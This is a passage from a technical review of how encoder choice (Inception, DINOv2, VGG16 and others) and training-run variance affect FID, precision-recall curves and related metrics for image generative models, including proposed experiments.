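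Their stronger argument is DINOv2's agreement with human error, though CLIP and MAE also matched people far better than Inception did. They add that DINOv2 needs fewer images, since its Fréchet distance had the same relative error with 20,000 samples as Inception's had with 50,000. They also count the Vendi scores in its favour because DINOv2 gave ordinary DiT the higher total, but this reasoning is close to circular, since they already knew which result they wanted.

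The size of the encoder also matters. On ImageNet, the Fréchet distance computed with the smallest DINOv2 matched human error less well than the distances computed with the three larger versions. Small versions of CLIP had the same weakness. Sykes and colleagues used the smallest DINOv2 for their experiments on whole curves, so the human study supports their choice of encoder less strongly than it supports the larger versions of DINOv2.

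### DINOv2 as the new default

Many papers have since added a DINOv2 distance to their results. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does so because the distance reportedly matches human judgement, but keeps an older standard evaluation for precision and recall. This makes sense for comparing with earlier papers, but it means the two scores that separate fidelity from diversity still rely on the older evaluation.

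The name "DINOv2" also covers several encoders. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a large image collection, compares the Fréchet distance under eight DINOv2 configurations that differ in size and in whether they use registers (extra inputs that reduce artefacts in the network's features). The scores change with the configuration. The eight rankings of five generative models have an agreement of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper calls strong. This implies an average rank correlation of about 0.77 between two configurations. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of five models is enough to lower the correlation to 0.8, so two papers that both report a DINOv2 distance could easily rank close competitors differently.

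For text-to-image models, the evidence for DINOv2 is weaker. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a distance that accounts for the prompt as well as the image. It tries every combination of 43 image encoders and 43 text encoders and compares the scores with human preferences. When the image encoders are grouped by the size of image they accept, the average correlation is 0.760 at Inception's size and 0.743 at the size that all the DINOv2 models use. These averages show no sign of the large advantage that DINOv2 had on ImageNet, though they don't compare the two encoders directly because they also reflect the text encoders.

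Among encoders trained on images and text together, those that classified ImageNet photographs most accurately had the highest median correlation with human preferences. People who rate a text-to-image model usually also judge whether the picture fits the prompt, so the encoder that best matches their preferences may not be the best one for measuring realism alone.

Vashist and colleagues object instead that changing the encoder leaves the Gaussian formula in place. They compare the DINOv2 distance with the Chamfer distance, which averages how far each sample is from its nearest neighbour in the other set. In two cases, one model wins on the DINOv2 distance but loses on both the fidelity and the coverage half of the Chamfer distance. In the first, IMM has a Chamfer fidelity of 67.01 and a coverage of 55.63, against 62.20 and 54.82 for a 50-step version of DiT (lower is better). In the second,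 the coverages are 54.09 and 53.91, too small a difference to be strong evidence without an error bar. Both cases support the objection, but they are disagreements between formulas, and no human ratings show which formula chose the better model.

### Two sampling rules that swap places

The clearest recent reversal comes from a paper about sampling, not evaluation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Prediction Horizons*, studied MeanFlow, a type of generator that turns noise into an image in very few steps. At each step, the network predicts the average direction of travel over a stretch of time, and the sampler then moves the image in that direction. They compared three rules for sampling in four steps, which differ only in what they ask the network at the third step:

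- **Local** asks about exactly the stretch that the sampler is going to cover.
- **Horizon** asks about a longer stretch from the same starting time.
- **Start** asks about a stretch of the usual length that begins slightly later.

They applied each rule to seven separately trained copies of a CIFAR-10 model and generated 10,000 images for each combination of copy and rule. They gave the same saved pixels to Inception and to the smallest DINOv2. The table gives averages over the seven copies, including the kernel distance (KID), which is similar to FID but doesn't fit Gaussians, and precision and recall from VGG16 features.

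| | Local | Horizon | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 14.21 | 12.91 | 12.39 |
| KID × 1,000, Inception (lower is better) | 5.81 | 4.91 | 3.51 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 (lower is better) | 150.7 | 147.6 | 165.4 |
| Precision, DINOv2 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Recall, DINOv2 | 0.362 | 0.392 | 0.365 |
| Precision, VGG16 | 0.746 | 0.649 | 0.672 |
| Recall, VGG16 | 0.419 | 0.545 | 0.506 |

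In all seven copies, Start beats Horizon on both Inception measures and loses to it on all three DINOv2 measures. If the two rules were equal on a measure, the same one would win all seven times with probability 1/64. For FID, the average gap is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.85. The reversal is therefore larger than the variation between training runs, at least for this architecture and training recipe.

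Start's DINOv2 distance is worse than even Local's on all seven copies, although Start has better FID and KID on all seven. Whether a paper recommended Start would therefore depend on whether it reported only FID or only the DINOv2 distance.

The precision ranking also changes between DINOv2 and VGG16. Horizon leads Start by 1.5 percentage points with DINOv2 and trails by 2.3 points with VGG16. The DINOv2 lead appears on every copy, but Wang and colleagues give only the averages for VGG16, so this reversal is less certain. Drawing 10,000 images per copy should produce a chance error of roughly a quarter of a point in the average difference, much less than the VGG16 gap, but one or two unusual copies could still account for a good part of that gap.

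Some conclusions hold with both DINOv2 and VGG16. Horizon has lower precision and higher recall than Local, and the highest recall of the three rules. The sizes of these differences change a lot with the encoder, as recall did for the Pokémon generators. Horizon's precision is 2 points below Local's with DINOv2 and almost 10 points below with VGG16.

Wang and colleagues note that they compared complete evaluation pipelines. Inception and DINOv2 resize and crop images differently, so their learned features may not explain the whole reversal. To test one technical cause, they recomputed the Inception scores on the rounded pixels that DINOv2 received, and Start's FID changed only from 12.380 to 12.388. They didn't ask people to judge the images, so nobody knows which order is right.

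The settings for Horizon and Start were also chosen by FID, as the best of 25 candidates for each rule on separate images. Neither setting was chosen for DINOv2, so any good result there would be accidental. Start's FID lead holds on fresh images, but it is weaker evidence of better pictures because FID was also used to choose the setting.

### Scoring with the features used in training

This worry is greater when a model trains directly on the features that later score it, because training can then improve the score by exploiting anything the encoder responds to, including properties that nobody cares about.

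Projected GAN is a likely example from the human study. Its training compares real and generated images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset also used to train Inception. On faces, Projected GAN and InsGen both had an FID of 3.46, but people misjudged whether images were real 12.0% of the time with Projected GAN and 25.5% with InsGen. On bedrooms, Projected GAN had an FID of 2.23 and a version of ADM had 2.20, but the human error rates were 14.2% for Projected GAN and 38.7% for ADM. With DINOv2 features, the distances on bedrooms were 636 for Projected GAN and 60 for ADM. These comparisons don't prove that the shared training data caused Projected GAN's misleadingly low FIDs, because the models differ in many other ways.

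DINOv2 is the new standard, and researchers have started to train on its features too. In *TWIST*, Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) work with fast text-to-image models that imitate a slower "teacher" and tend to return nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt. They train a small network to adjust the starting noise so that the DINOv2 features of a batch vary in the same way as those of the teacher's images. An optional second stage generates several hundred candidates and keeps 32 that score well on quality and differ from one another in DINOv2 features. They then measure precision and recall against the teacher's images, using a larger DINOv2 model.

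To see how much of the gain depends on DINOv2, they recalculated the Vendi score with CLIP and with DreamSim, which combines several encoders and adjusts them to match human judgements of similarity. The table gives the scores for SDXL-Turbo, one of the three fast models. MoNO is a competing method that optimises the noise separately for each image.

| | DINOv2 | CLIP | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
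| Original fast model | 3.30 | 1.72 | 3.03 |
| TWIST | 3.74 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| MoNO | 4.39 | 1.95 | 4.24 |
| TWIST with selection | 5.53 | 2.00 | 4.15 |

TWIST improves on the original model by 13% with DINOv2, 5% with CLIP and 14% with DreamSim, so it did not merely overfit to one encoder. The comparison with MoNO varies more with the encoder. TWIST with selection leads MoNO by 26% with DINOv2 and 3% with CLIP, but trails by 2% with DreamSim. On a second fast model, DMD2, it leads by 28%, 6% and 1%, respectively.

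The gaps of a few percent have no error bars, so the DreamSim result is too weak to call a reversal. The drop from 26% to about zero is much larger and is the more important finding. Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues note that the lead is largest in the space where the selection takes place. DreamSim isn't fully independent of DINOv2, because one of its parts is the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor.

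They rechecked only the Vendi score. On SDXL-Turbo, TWIST with selection also has a much higher recall than MoNO (0.445 against 0.262), but recall was measured only with DINOv2 features. This lead might shrink just as much with another encoder.

Training on the scoring features can raise one score and lower another. Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues trained one variant on the features used in the evaluation, a single summary vector for each image from the larger DINOv2. Recall rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.187, but precision fell from 0.554 to 0.458. The standard version, which trains on separate vectors for small patches of the image, preserved more image quality.

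A generator can also be built on the same features as the metric. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a sampling method on several models, including SeFi-Image, which generates images in a space built on DINOv2 features. The method has the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the best CMMD, a distance based on CLIP features, in eight. The exception is SeFi-Image on the photograph collection COCO, where the method scores 0.602 and two alternatives score 0.559 and 0.579 (lower is better). The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that model, which seems right. But a single exception with no error bar is only weak evidence that the DINOv2 distance is biased for SeFi-Image.

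These cases are a reason to score a model with at least one encoder that was not used to train it, choose its settings or select its images. For a model trained with DINOv2 features, even a flawed score based on Inception features adds information.

### Medical images and text

An encoder trained on medical images is not always better for evaluating generated medical images than one trained on everyday photographs, such as those in ImageNet. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025), which is about retinal images, describes a 2024 experiment by Woodland and colleagues in which features learned from radiology images matched human judgements of realism less well than features learned from ImageNet. One possible reason is that a network trained to find disease learns to ignore much of what makes a scan look real.

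Realism may also be the wrong goal, since many researchers generate medical images to train diagnostic classifiers. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* therefore compares distances from different encoders, including one trained on retinal images, with classifier performance. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) includes the Fréchet distance with both Inception and DINOv2 among its 16 metrics. Stein and colleagues accept that the model with the best DINOv2 distance may not produce the best training data, and leave open whether their advice applies to medical images.

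Text generators, like image generators, can change rank when the encoder changes. MAUVE uses a language model as its encoder and compares passages through the vectors the model assigns to them, so a writing fault that leaves those vectors unchanged can't lower the score.

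## How uncertain the curves are, and whether the encoder changes that

A published precision-recall curve usually comes from one training run, one set of generated images and one encoder. A new random seed would give a slightly different curve, so a gap between two models' curves means little unless it is larger than that difference.

### Four sources of spread

- **The real sample.** Another draw of reference images would give another estimate.
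- **The sampling seed.** The same trained model produces a different set of images each time.
- **The training seed.** Training the same architecture again on the same data gives a different model.
- **The encoder.** Another network, or another version of the same one, gives different features for the same images.

Error bars often cover only one of these sources of uncertainty. For example, *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) derives a confidence interval for the gap between two models, measured by the average difference in the log-probabilities they assign to test examples. The interval accounts for the choice of test examples but treats both models as fixed, so it doesn't indicate whether the better model would still score higher after retraining.

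Morales and colleagues give two definitions that separate some of these sources. Let D be any score that compares P with Q, and let θ be the random start of a training run, which leads to a generated distribution Q_θ. Then

$$U_{\text{model}} = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[D(P, Q_\theta)\big], \qquad U_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\theta,\,\text{samples}}\big[D(\hat P, \hat Q_\theta)\big],$$

where P̂ and Q̂_θ are the finite samples that an evaluator actually has. Model uncertainty is the variance that would remain with unlimited samples. Total uncertainty adds the chance variation in the real and generated samples. A standard identity splits the total into two parts:

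$$U_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[\hat D \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb E_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[\hat D \mid \theta]\big).$$

The first part is the variance between training runs after averaging over many samples from each. The second is the average variance between samples from a single run. Neither part includes variance from changing the encoder, because the encoder is part of the score D, which both definitions hold fixed.

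Morales and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from proven error bounds. A bound describes the worst case and doesn't show how much the scores vary from run to run.

A score with a small variance can still be inaccurate. Repeating the earlier test with two matching sets of landscapes would probably give improved precision values close to 0.73, although the true value is 1.

### Bands from repeated training

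To show the uncertainty of a whole curve, Morales and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Train many copies of the model with different random starts.
2. Generate a set of samples from each copy and estimate its curve at the same 500 slopes λ. They use the nearest-neighbour approach developed by Sykes and colleagues.
3. Interpolate every curve to the same evenly spaced recall values between 0 and 1.
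4. At each recall value, plot the mean precision and a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

They prefer percentiles to a standard deviation because a few failed runs can inflate the standard deviation and push the upper limit above 1. With 30 copies, about three curves lie above the band and three below it at each recall value. They call the band an 80% confidence interval, but it shows the spread of single runs, which is much larger than the uncertainty of the mean curve.

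Step 3 is necessary because two curves generally have different recalls at the same λ. But it can make the band very wide near the high-recall end, where a curve can drop vertically, even when the runs are nearly identical. Suppose two runs both have a precision of 0.9, but one curve ends at a recall of 0.80 and the other at 0.82. At a recall of 0.81, the first has a precision of 0 and the second has a precision of 0.9.

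Measuring the spread along each line from the origin avoids this problem and treats precision and recall alike. Morales and colleagues include such plots in an appendix but find them harder to read. The calculation is simple because recall is always precision divided by λ, so one number describes the error at each slope. The precision and recall of an ordinary classifier have no fixed ratio, and *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve* (2023) works out their joint uncertainty at each point.

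### Thirty models of a ring

Morales and colleagues tested the procedure on 20,000 points in two dimensions, which form eight clusters of different widths around a circle. They used half of the points for training and half for validation. They trained small diffusion networks with one, two, four or eight blocks of layers, with 30 copies at each depth.

The bands were narrowest at depths two and four. At depth one, a few copies had very good curves, but the results varied widely. At depth eight, the band widened again. Morales and colleagues suggest that the shallow networks often get stuck in poor solutions and that the deepest ones overfit. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. Training also lasted longer for the deeper networks (10,000 passes through the data at depths one and two, 15,000 at depth four and 20,000 at depth eight), so depth was not the only difference.

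They then compared depths two and four with a paired t-test at each recall value. Depth four was significantly better at 44.2% of those values. They did not correct for running so many tests, and acknowledge that a proper analysis would.

If the two depths were equally good, about 5% of the tests would still be significant on average. But neighbouring points on a curve carry almost the same information, so false positives occur in long stretches. In the extreme case where all points rose and fell together, the whole curve would have a 5% chance of being significant. The 44.2% is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than 221 significant results from independent tests would be.

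A permutation test, one of the alternatives they recommend, would solve this. An analyst would shuffle the depth labels among the 60 curves thousands of times and count how often the significant share reaches 44.2%. The test would also remove the need to pair the runs. The third copy at depth two doesn't correspond to any particular copy at depth four, so listing the copies in a different order could change the percentage. Even a corrected result would show only where depth four is better, not how much better, since a tiny difference can be significant and a large one can miss the threshold.

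In a second experiment, Morales and colleagues fixed the depth at four and reduced the dataset from 20,000 points to 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000. The bands widened and the average curves fell. Less training data probably explains much of this, but the validation half shrank too. If the curves were computed against that half, part of the change comes from the smaller validation set. All 30 copies at a given size were trained on the same points, so the bands also leave out the variation between training samples. At the smallest size, a different sample of 2,500 training points might have shifted the whole band.

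These experiments can't show what an encoder does, because two-dimensional points don't need one. Morales and colleagues warn that for images "feature choice will interact with the measured uncertainty", but they don't test this.

### How an encoder could change the band

The warning is easy to justify in theory. In the earlier example, the real images are split equally between cats and dogs, and each species equally between indoor and outdoor scenes. Suppose a model always generates equal numbers of cats and dogs, but its share of indoor scenes varies with the training seed, at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in five runs. An encoder that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes gives precisions at λ = 1 of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. An encoder that keeps only the species gives 1 every time, so the spread between runs disappears.

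An encoder can also create spread between training runs. Suppose half of the runs produce only cats in both settings, and the other half produce only indoor scenes with both species. With full information, every run has the same curve, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. With the species encoder, the highest recall stays at 0.5 for the cat runs but rises to 1 for the indoor runs. Discarding information never lowers a true curve, but it can widen or narrow the band around the curves.

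Neither effect depends on sample size, so the question is how large they are for real models and real encoders.

### Twenty-five training runs, ten samples from each

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) give the best measurements of how much scores vary between training runs and between sets of samples from the same model. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B, a mid-sized transformer that generates ImageNet pictures from noise, for 400,000 steps each. They then drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each copy, without guidance, and compared all 250 sets with the same real images.

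For each metric, the table shows the spread between runs, which is the standard deviation of the 25 run averages, and the spread between samples, which is the typical standard deviation among the ten sets from one run. Precision, recall, density and coverage all use Inception features.

| | Mean | Spread between runs | Spread between samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Inception (FID) | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 3.19 |
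| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 708.6 | 6.106 | 1.268 | 4.82 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.00324 | 0.00284 | 1.14 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.00121 | 0.00438 | 0.28 |
| Density | 0.442 | 0.00526 | 0.00374 | 1.41 |
| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.00175 | 0.00156 | 1.12 |

FID varies far more between retrained models than between sets of images sampled from the same model. The best and worst of the 250 scores were 33.59 and 35.69, although every model was trained with the same recipe. Generating more images from one model therefore hardly reduces this uncertainty. For precision, retraining and resampling contribute about equally.

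The table also gives a rough idea of which gaps between models are too large to put down to chance. If two recipes have the spreads shown here, and a researcher trains each once and draws 50,000 images from each, a difference in precision or recall would have to exceed about 0.012 to fall outside the usual 95% range of chance differences. That threshold applies to this model and these features, and it would be higher with fewer images.

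### Where the training spread comes from

A new training seed changes the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random noise that the training method adds at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied these one at a time. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the full spread in FID, compared with 67% for the initial weights and 51% for the data order. The percentages add up to more than 100 partly because standard deviations don't simply add. The ranking was the same for Inception precision, at 66%, 64% and 55%, though the first two are too close to rank with confidence.

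They also repeated the training 24 times with all three fixed. Tiny rounding differences between runs on several processors still made the final weights differ, typically by 5–6% of their overall size. Despite this, FID barely changed, with a spread of only 0.047 between runs.

These results imply that a study that changed only the initial weights would miss part of the spread, although the definition of model uncertainty attributes the variation to the random start. An initialisation that does well with one data order and noise also doesn't reliably do well with another. When Dufour and colleagues combined ten initialisations with 15 choices of data order and noise, the initialisation with the best average result came first for only five of the 15 choices.

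### Why recall hardly varies between runs

Sampling noise alone can account for the recall ratio of 0.28, so the data don't show any training effect. Each run average comes from only ten samples and still contains some of that noise. If all 25 networks were identical, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.00438/√10 = 0.00139, slightly more than the observed 0.00121. A training effect could be hidden in the noise, but one with a standard deviation much above 0.001 would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

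Dufour and colleagues attribute the large sampling spread to the placement of the balls. Recall depends on the balls around generated images, which change with every new sample, while the balls around real images stay the same in all 250 evaluations. When a ball moves, many nearby real images can gain or lose coverage together.

To check this, they compared each metric with a binomial benchmark. If a score p is the share of successes in N independent trials with the same chance of success, its standard deviation is

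$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

| | Observed spread between samples | Binomial benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.00284 | 0.00224 | 1.27 |
| Recall | 0.00438 | 0.00208 | 2.11 |
| Coverage | 0.00156 | 0.00186 | 0.84 |

The standard deviation of recall is about twice what it would be if its 50,000 outcomes were independent, so they estimate recall about as well as 11,000 independent outcomes would. The dependence can be very weak, because with 50,000 outcomes an average correlation of about 0.00007 between pairs is enough to double the standard deviation.

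Coverage varies less than the benchmark, which Dufour and colleagues call a floor. One reason is that some real images are almost always covered and others almost never, so they contribute little variation.

The value for precision is harder to explain. With fixed balls and independently generated images, the binomial formula should hold almost exactly, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a 27% excess over 250 evaluations. Something else must have added variation, so the moving balls may not account for all of recall's excess either. Keeping the generated balls fixed and redrawing the real images would test this directly.

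That test would also show how much the result depends on the study's design. If Dufour and colleagues had redrawn the real images and kept the generated ones, the balls used to compute precision would have changed while those used for recall stayed fixed, so precision would probably have been the noisier of the two. Their numbers leave out the uncertainty from the choice of real images. That uncertainty matters less when comparing two models on the same reference set than when judging one model alone.

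### Does DINOv2 make the results more or less certain?

Relative to the mean score, retraining has a smaller effect on the DINOv2 distance than on the Inception distance. The spread between training runs falls from 1.26% of the mean with Inception to 0.86% with DINOv2, and the spread between samples falls from 0.39% to 0.18%. The ratio of training to sampling spread still rises, from 3.19 to 4.82, because the sampling spread shrinks by a larger proportion.

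We can also compare the spread between runs with the effect of a large, known change in the model, since percentages of the mean are not ideal for comparing distances on different scales. Turning on well-chosen guidance lowered FID from 34.74 to 7.42 and the DINOv2 distance from 708.6 to 289.8. The first drop is 62 times the spread between runs, and the second is 69 times. By this measure, the two encoders distinguish a real change from random variation in training almost equally well.

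DINOv2's advantage also depends on the generator's size. Dufour and colleagues trained 19 to 25 copies at each of four sizes for up to two million steps. The table gives the spread between runs as a percentage of the mean, using the median over 19 checkpoints.

| | SiT-S (smallest) | SiT-B | SiT-L | SiT-XL (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Inception (FID) | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.44 |
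| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| Precision, Inception | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Recall, Inception | 0.42 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

They describe DINOv2 as the less variable measure at every model size, but for the largest model the two distances have practically the same relative spread. The distances are not more repeatable for larger models, although precision is.

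Strangely, the recall values are about three times as variable at the two middle sizes as at the others. They also conflict with the main experiment, which found a spread of only 0.39% for SiT-B at 400,000 steps, while the lowest spread for SiT-B at any checkpoint here is 1.17%. Sampling noise might explain both the pattern and the conflict. In the main experiment, it would leave a spread of about 0.44% if ten samples were averaged per run and 1.4% if only one were used, very close to the two levels in the table. But Dufour and colleagues describe ten samples for every checkpoint, so the cause is unclear, and the higher values are not good evidence that retraining changes recall.

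The two encoders put the 25 SiT-B runs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between their average distances. This is strong evidence that the runs really differ in quality, at least as Fréchet distances measure it. The match is much closer than for models built in different ways, whose order often changes with the encoder. One likely reason is that runs of the same recipe differ mainly in how well training went, while different recipes tend to have different faults.

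None of this shows directly how an encoder affects the uncertainty of precision and recall, because Dufour and colleagues computed those two metrics only on Inception features. Their results for the Fréchet distance may not carry over, since precision and recall behave differently from the Fréchet distance even on Inception features. The two metrics also estimate only the ends of the curve, so the study doesn't measure uncertainty in the middle.

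### Randomness inside the encoder

The encoder itself can add uncertainty. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Model-Based Synthetic Image Quality Metrics* (Bench and Thomas, 2025) measures this with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Dropout is normally on only during training. If it stays on during evaluation, the same image gets a slightly different vector each time, and the variation is a rough measure of the encoder's uncertainty.

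They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector (here 256 numbers) and then tries to reconstruct the image from it. They trained it on about 9,000 dog photographs with a dropout rate of 10%. They then passed each test image through the encoder 200 times, which gave 200 Fréchet distances from the same reference set. The last column of the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

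| Test images | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photographs | 25.9 | 0.019 | 0.07% |
| With 2% noise | 29.2 | 0.021 | 0.07% |
| With small copies of the photograph pasted on | 50.3 | 0.030 | 0.06% |
| With small pictures of other things pasted on | 62.2 | 0.042 | 0.07% |
| Photographs without dogs | 143.9 | 0.085 | 0.06% |

Bench and Thomas emphasise that the standard deviation grows as the images become less like the training data. But it grows almost exactly in proportion to the distance, so it adds little that the distance doesn't already show.

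Bench, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into using stochastic embedding representations for evaluating the trustworthiness of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, applied the same idea with dropout inside Inception and 20 passes per image. The relative spread ranged from about 0.03% to 0.2%, without a steady trend. Here the standard deviation did add information, because mammograms and celebrity faces had similar distances from ImageNet photographs (365 and 321) but standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.11, respectively. This fits the common view that Inception is less reliable for medical images.

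However, a low spread doesn't prove that the encoder is reliable. When Bench and colleagues added more and more noise to ImageNet photographs, the spread rose and then fell, even though the images had lost most of their content. They don't claim to have shown that the spread is a valid measure of uncertainty, since there is no independent standard for how trustworthy FID is on a given dataset.

Dropout probably also understates the uncertainty about which encoder to use. It makes small changes to one network, and standard dropout changes it differently for each image, so much of the effect averages out over thousands of images. Switching encoders changes all the vectors consistently, so averaging can't remove the effect. Redrawing the weights of an untrained VGG, as Lee and colleagues did, changed the Fréchet distance hundreds of times more, relative to its mean, than dropout did. Untrained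 networks are an extreme case, but trained encoders also gave very different recalls for the same Pokémon pictures.

The choice of encoder can change the absolute values of precision and recall far more than the choice of seed. It affects comparisons between models less, because some of the shift is common to all of them. Measuring how much is common requires experiments that combine several encoders with repeated training.

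### The missing experiment

No published study seems to report the run-to-run spread of precision and recall under several encoders. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023), the radiology experiment described earlier, used 11 encoders to score 16 generators, one for each combination of four image types and four training variants. The rankings were volatile with encoders trained on medical images. But the study measured Fréchet distance, not precision and recall, and because it didn't repeat the training, it can't separate the effect of a variant from that of the random seed. More recent work on recall often uses a single encoder. *CADMA*, for example, uses a large DINOv2 for all its image experiments.

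Wang and colleagues' study of MeanFlow sampling rules comes closest to testing whether the encoder changes the uncertainty, since it scored seven trained copies with both DINOv2 and VGG16. But it reported only averages for VGG16, so readers can't compare the spread between copies under the two encoders.

A suitable experiment would have five steps.

1. Train about 25 copies of each of two recipes, changing the initial weights, data order and training noise every time.
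2. Draw several sets of images from each copy and save the pixels, so that every encoder scores exactly the same images.
3. Pass the images through several encoders, including more than one version of DINOv2 and several draws of a random network. Use the same preprocessing where possible.
4. Estimate whole curves with one method, and repeat the estimates with separate sets of real images.
5. For each λ, split the variation into its sources.

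With one recipe and one real reference set, the last step could use the model

$$\hat\alpha_{ets} = m_e + T_t + I_{et} + S_{ets},$$

where m_e is the average precision under encoder e, T_t is the part of training run t's effect that all encoders share, I_et is the part that depends on the encoder, and S_ets is the remaining variation between samples. If I_et is always close to zero, the encoder shifts the band up or down without changing its width or the order of the runs. A large I_et would confirm the interaction that Morales and colleagues expect. The sampling terms need separate treatment, because encoders that score the same images will share some of the sampling noise.

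Dividing the gap between the two recipes by the spread between runs shows whether an encoder can distinguish the recipes. This ratio is a better basis for comparing encoders than the raw width of a band. Raw width is an unfair comparison because precision can't exceed 1, so an encoder that gives every run a high score leaves little room for variation. Under the binomial formula with 50,000 images, the sampling spread is 0.0022 at a precision of 0.5 and 0.0010 at 0.95.

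Twenty-five runs are enough to detect large differences in spread but not small ones. If each encoder scored a separate set of 25 runs, the ratio of their estimated standard deviations would range from about 0.66 to 1.5 by chance, even if the true values were equal. Scoring the same runs with every encoder makes the comparison more precise when the encoders' scores are correlated, as the two Fréchet distances were.

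Training takes most of the compute, and Dufour and colleagues have already done it for one recipe. Their experiments took about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They also passed the 250 image sets from the main experiment through DINOv2 to compute the Fréchet distance. Computing precision, recall and whole curves from those features would require no new training and would give the first direct comparison of the run-to-run spread under Inception and DINOv2.
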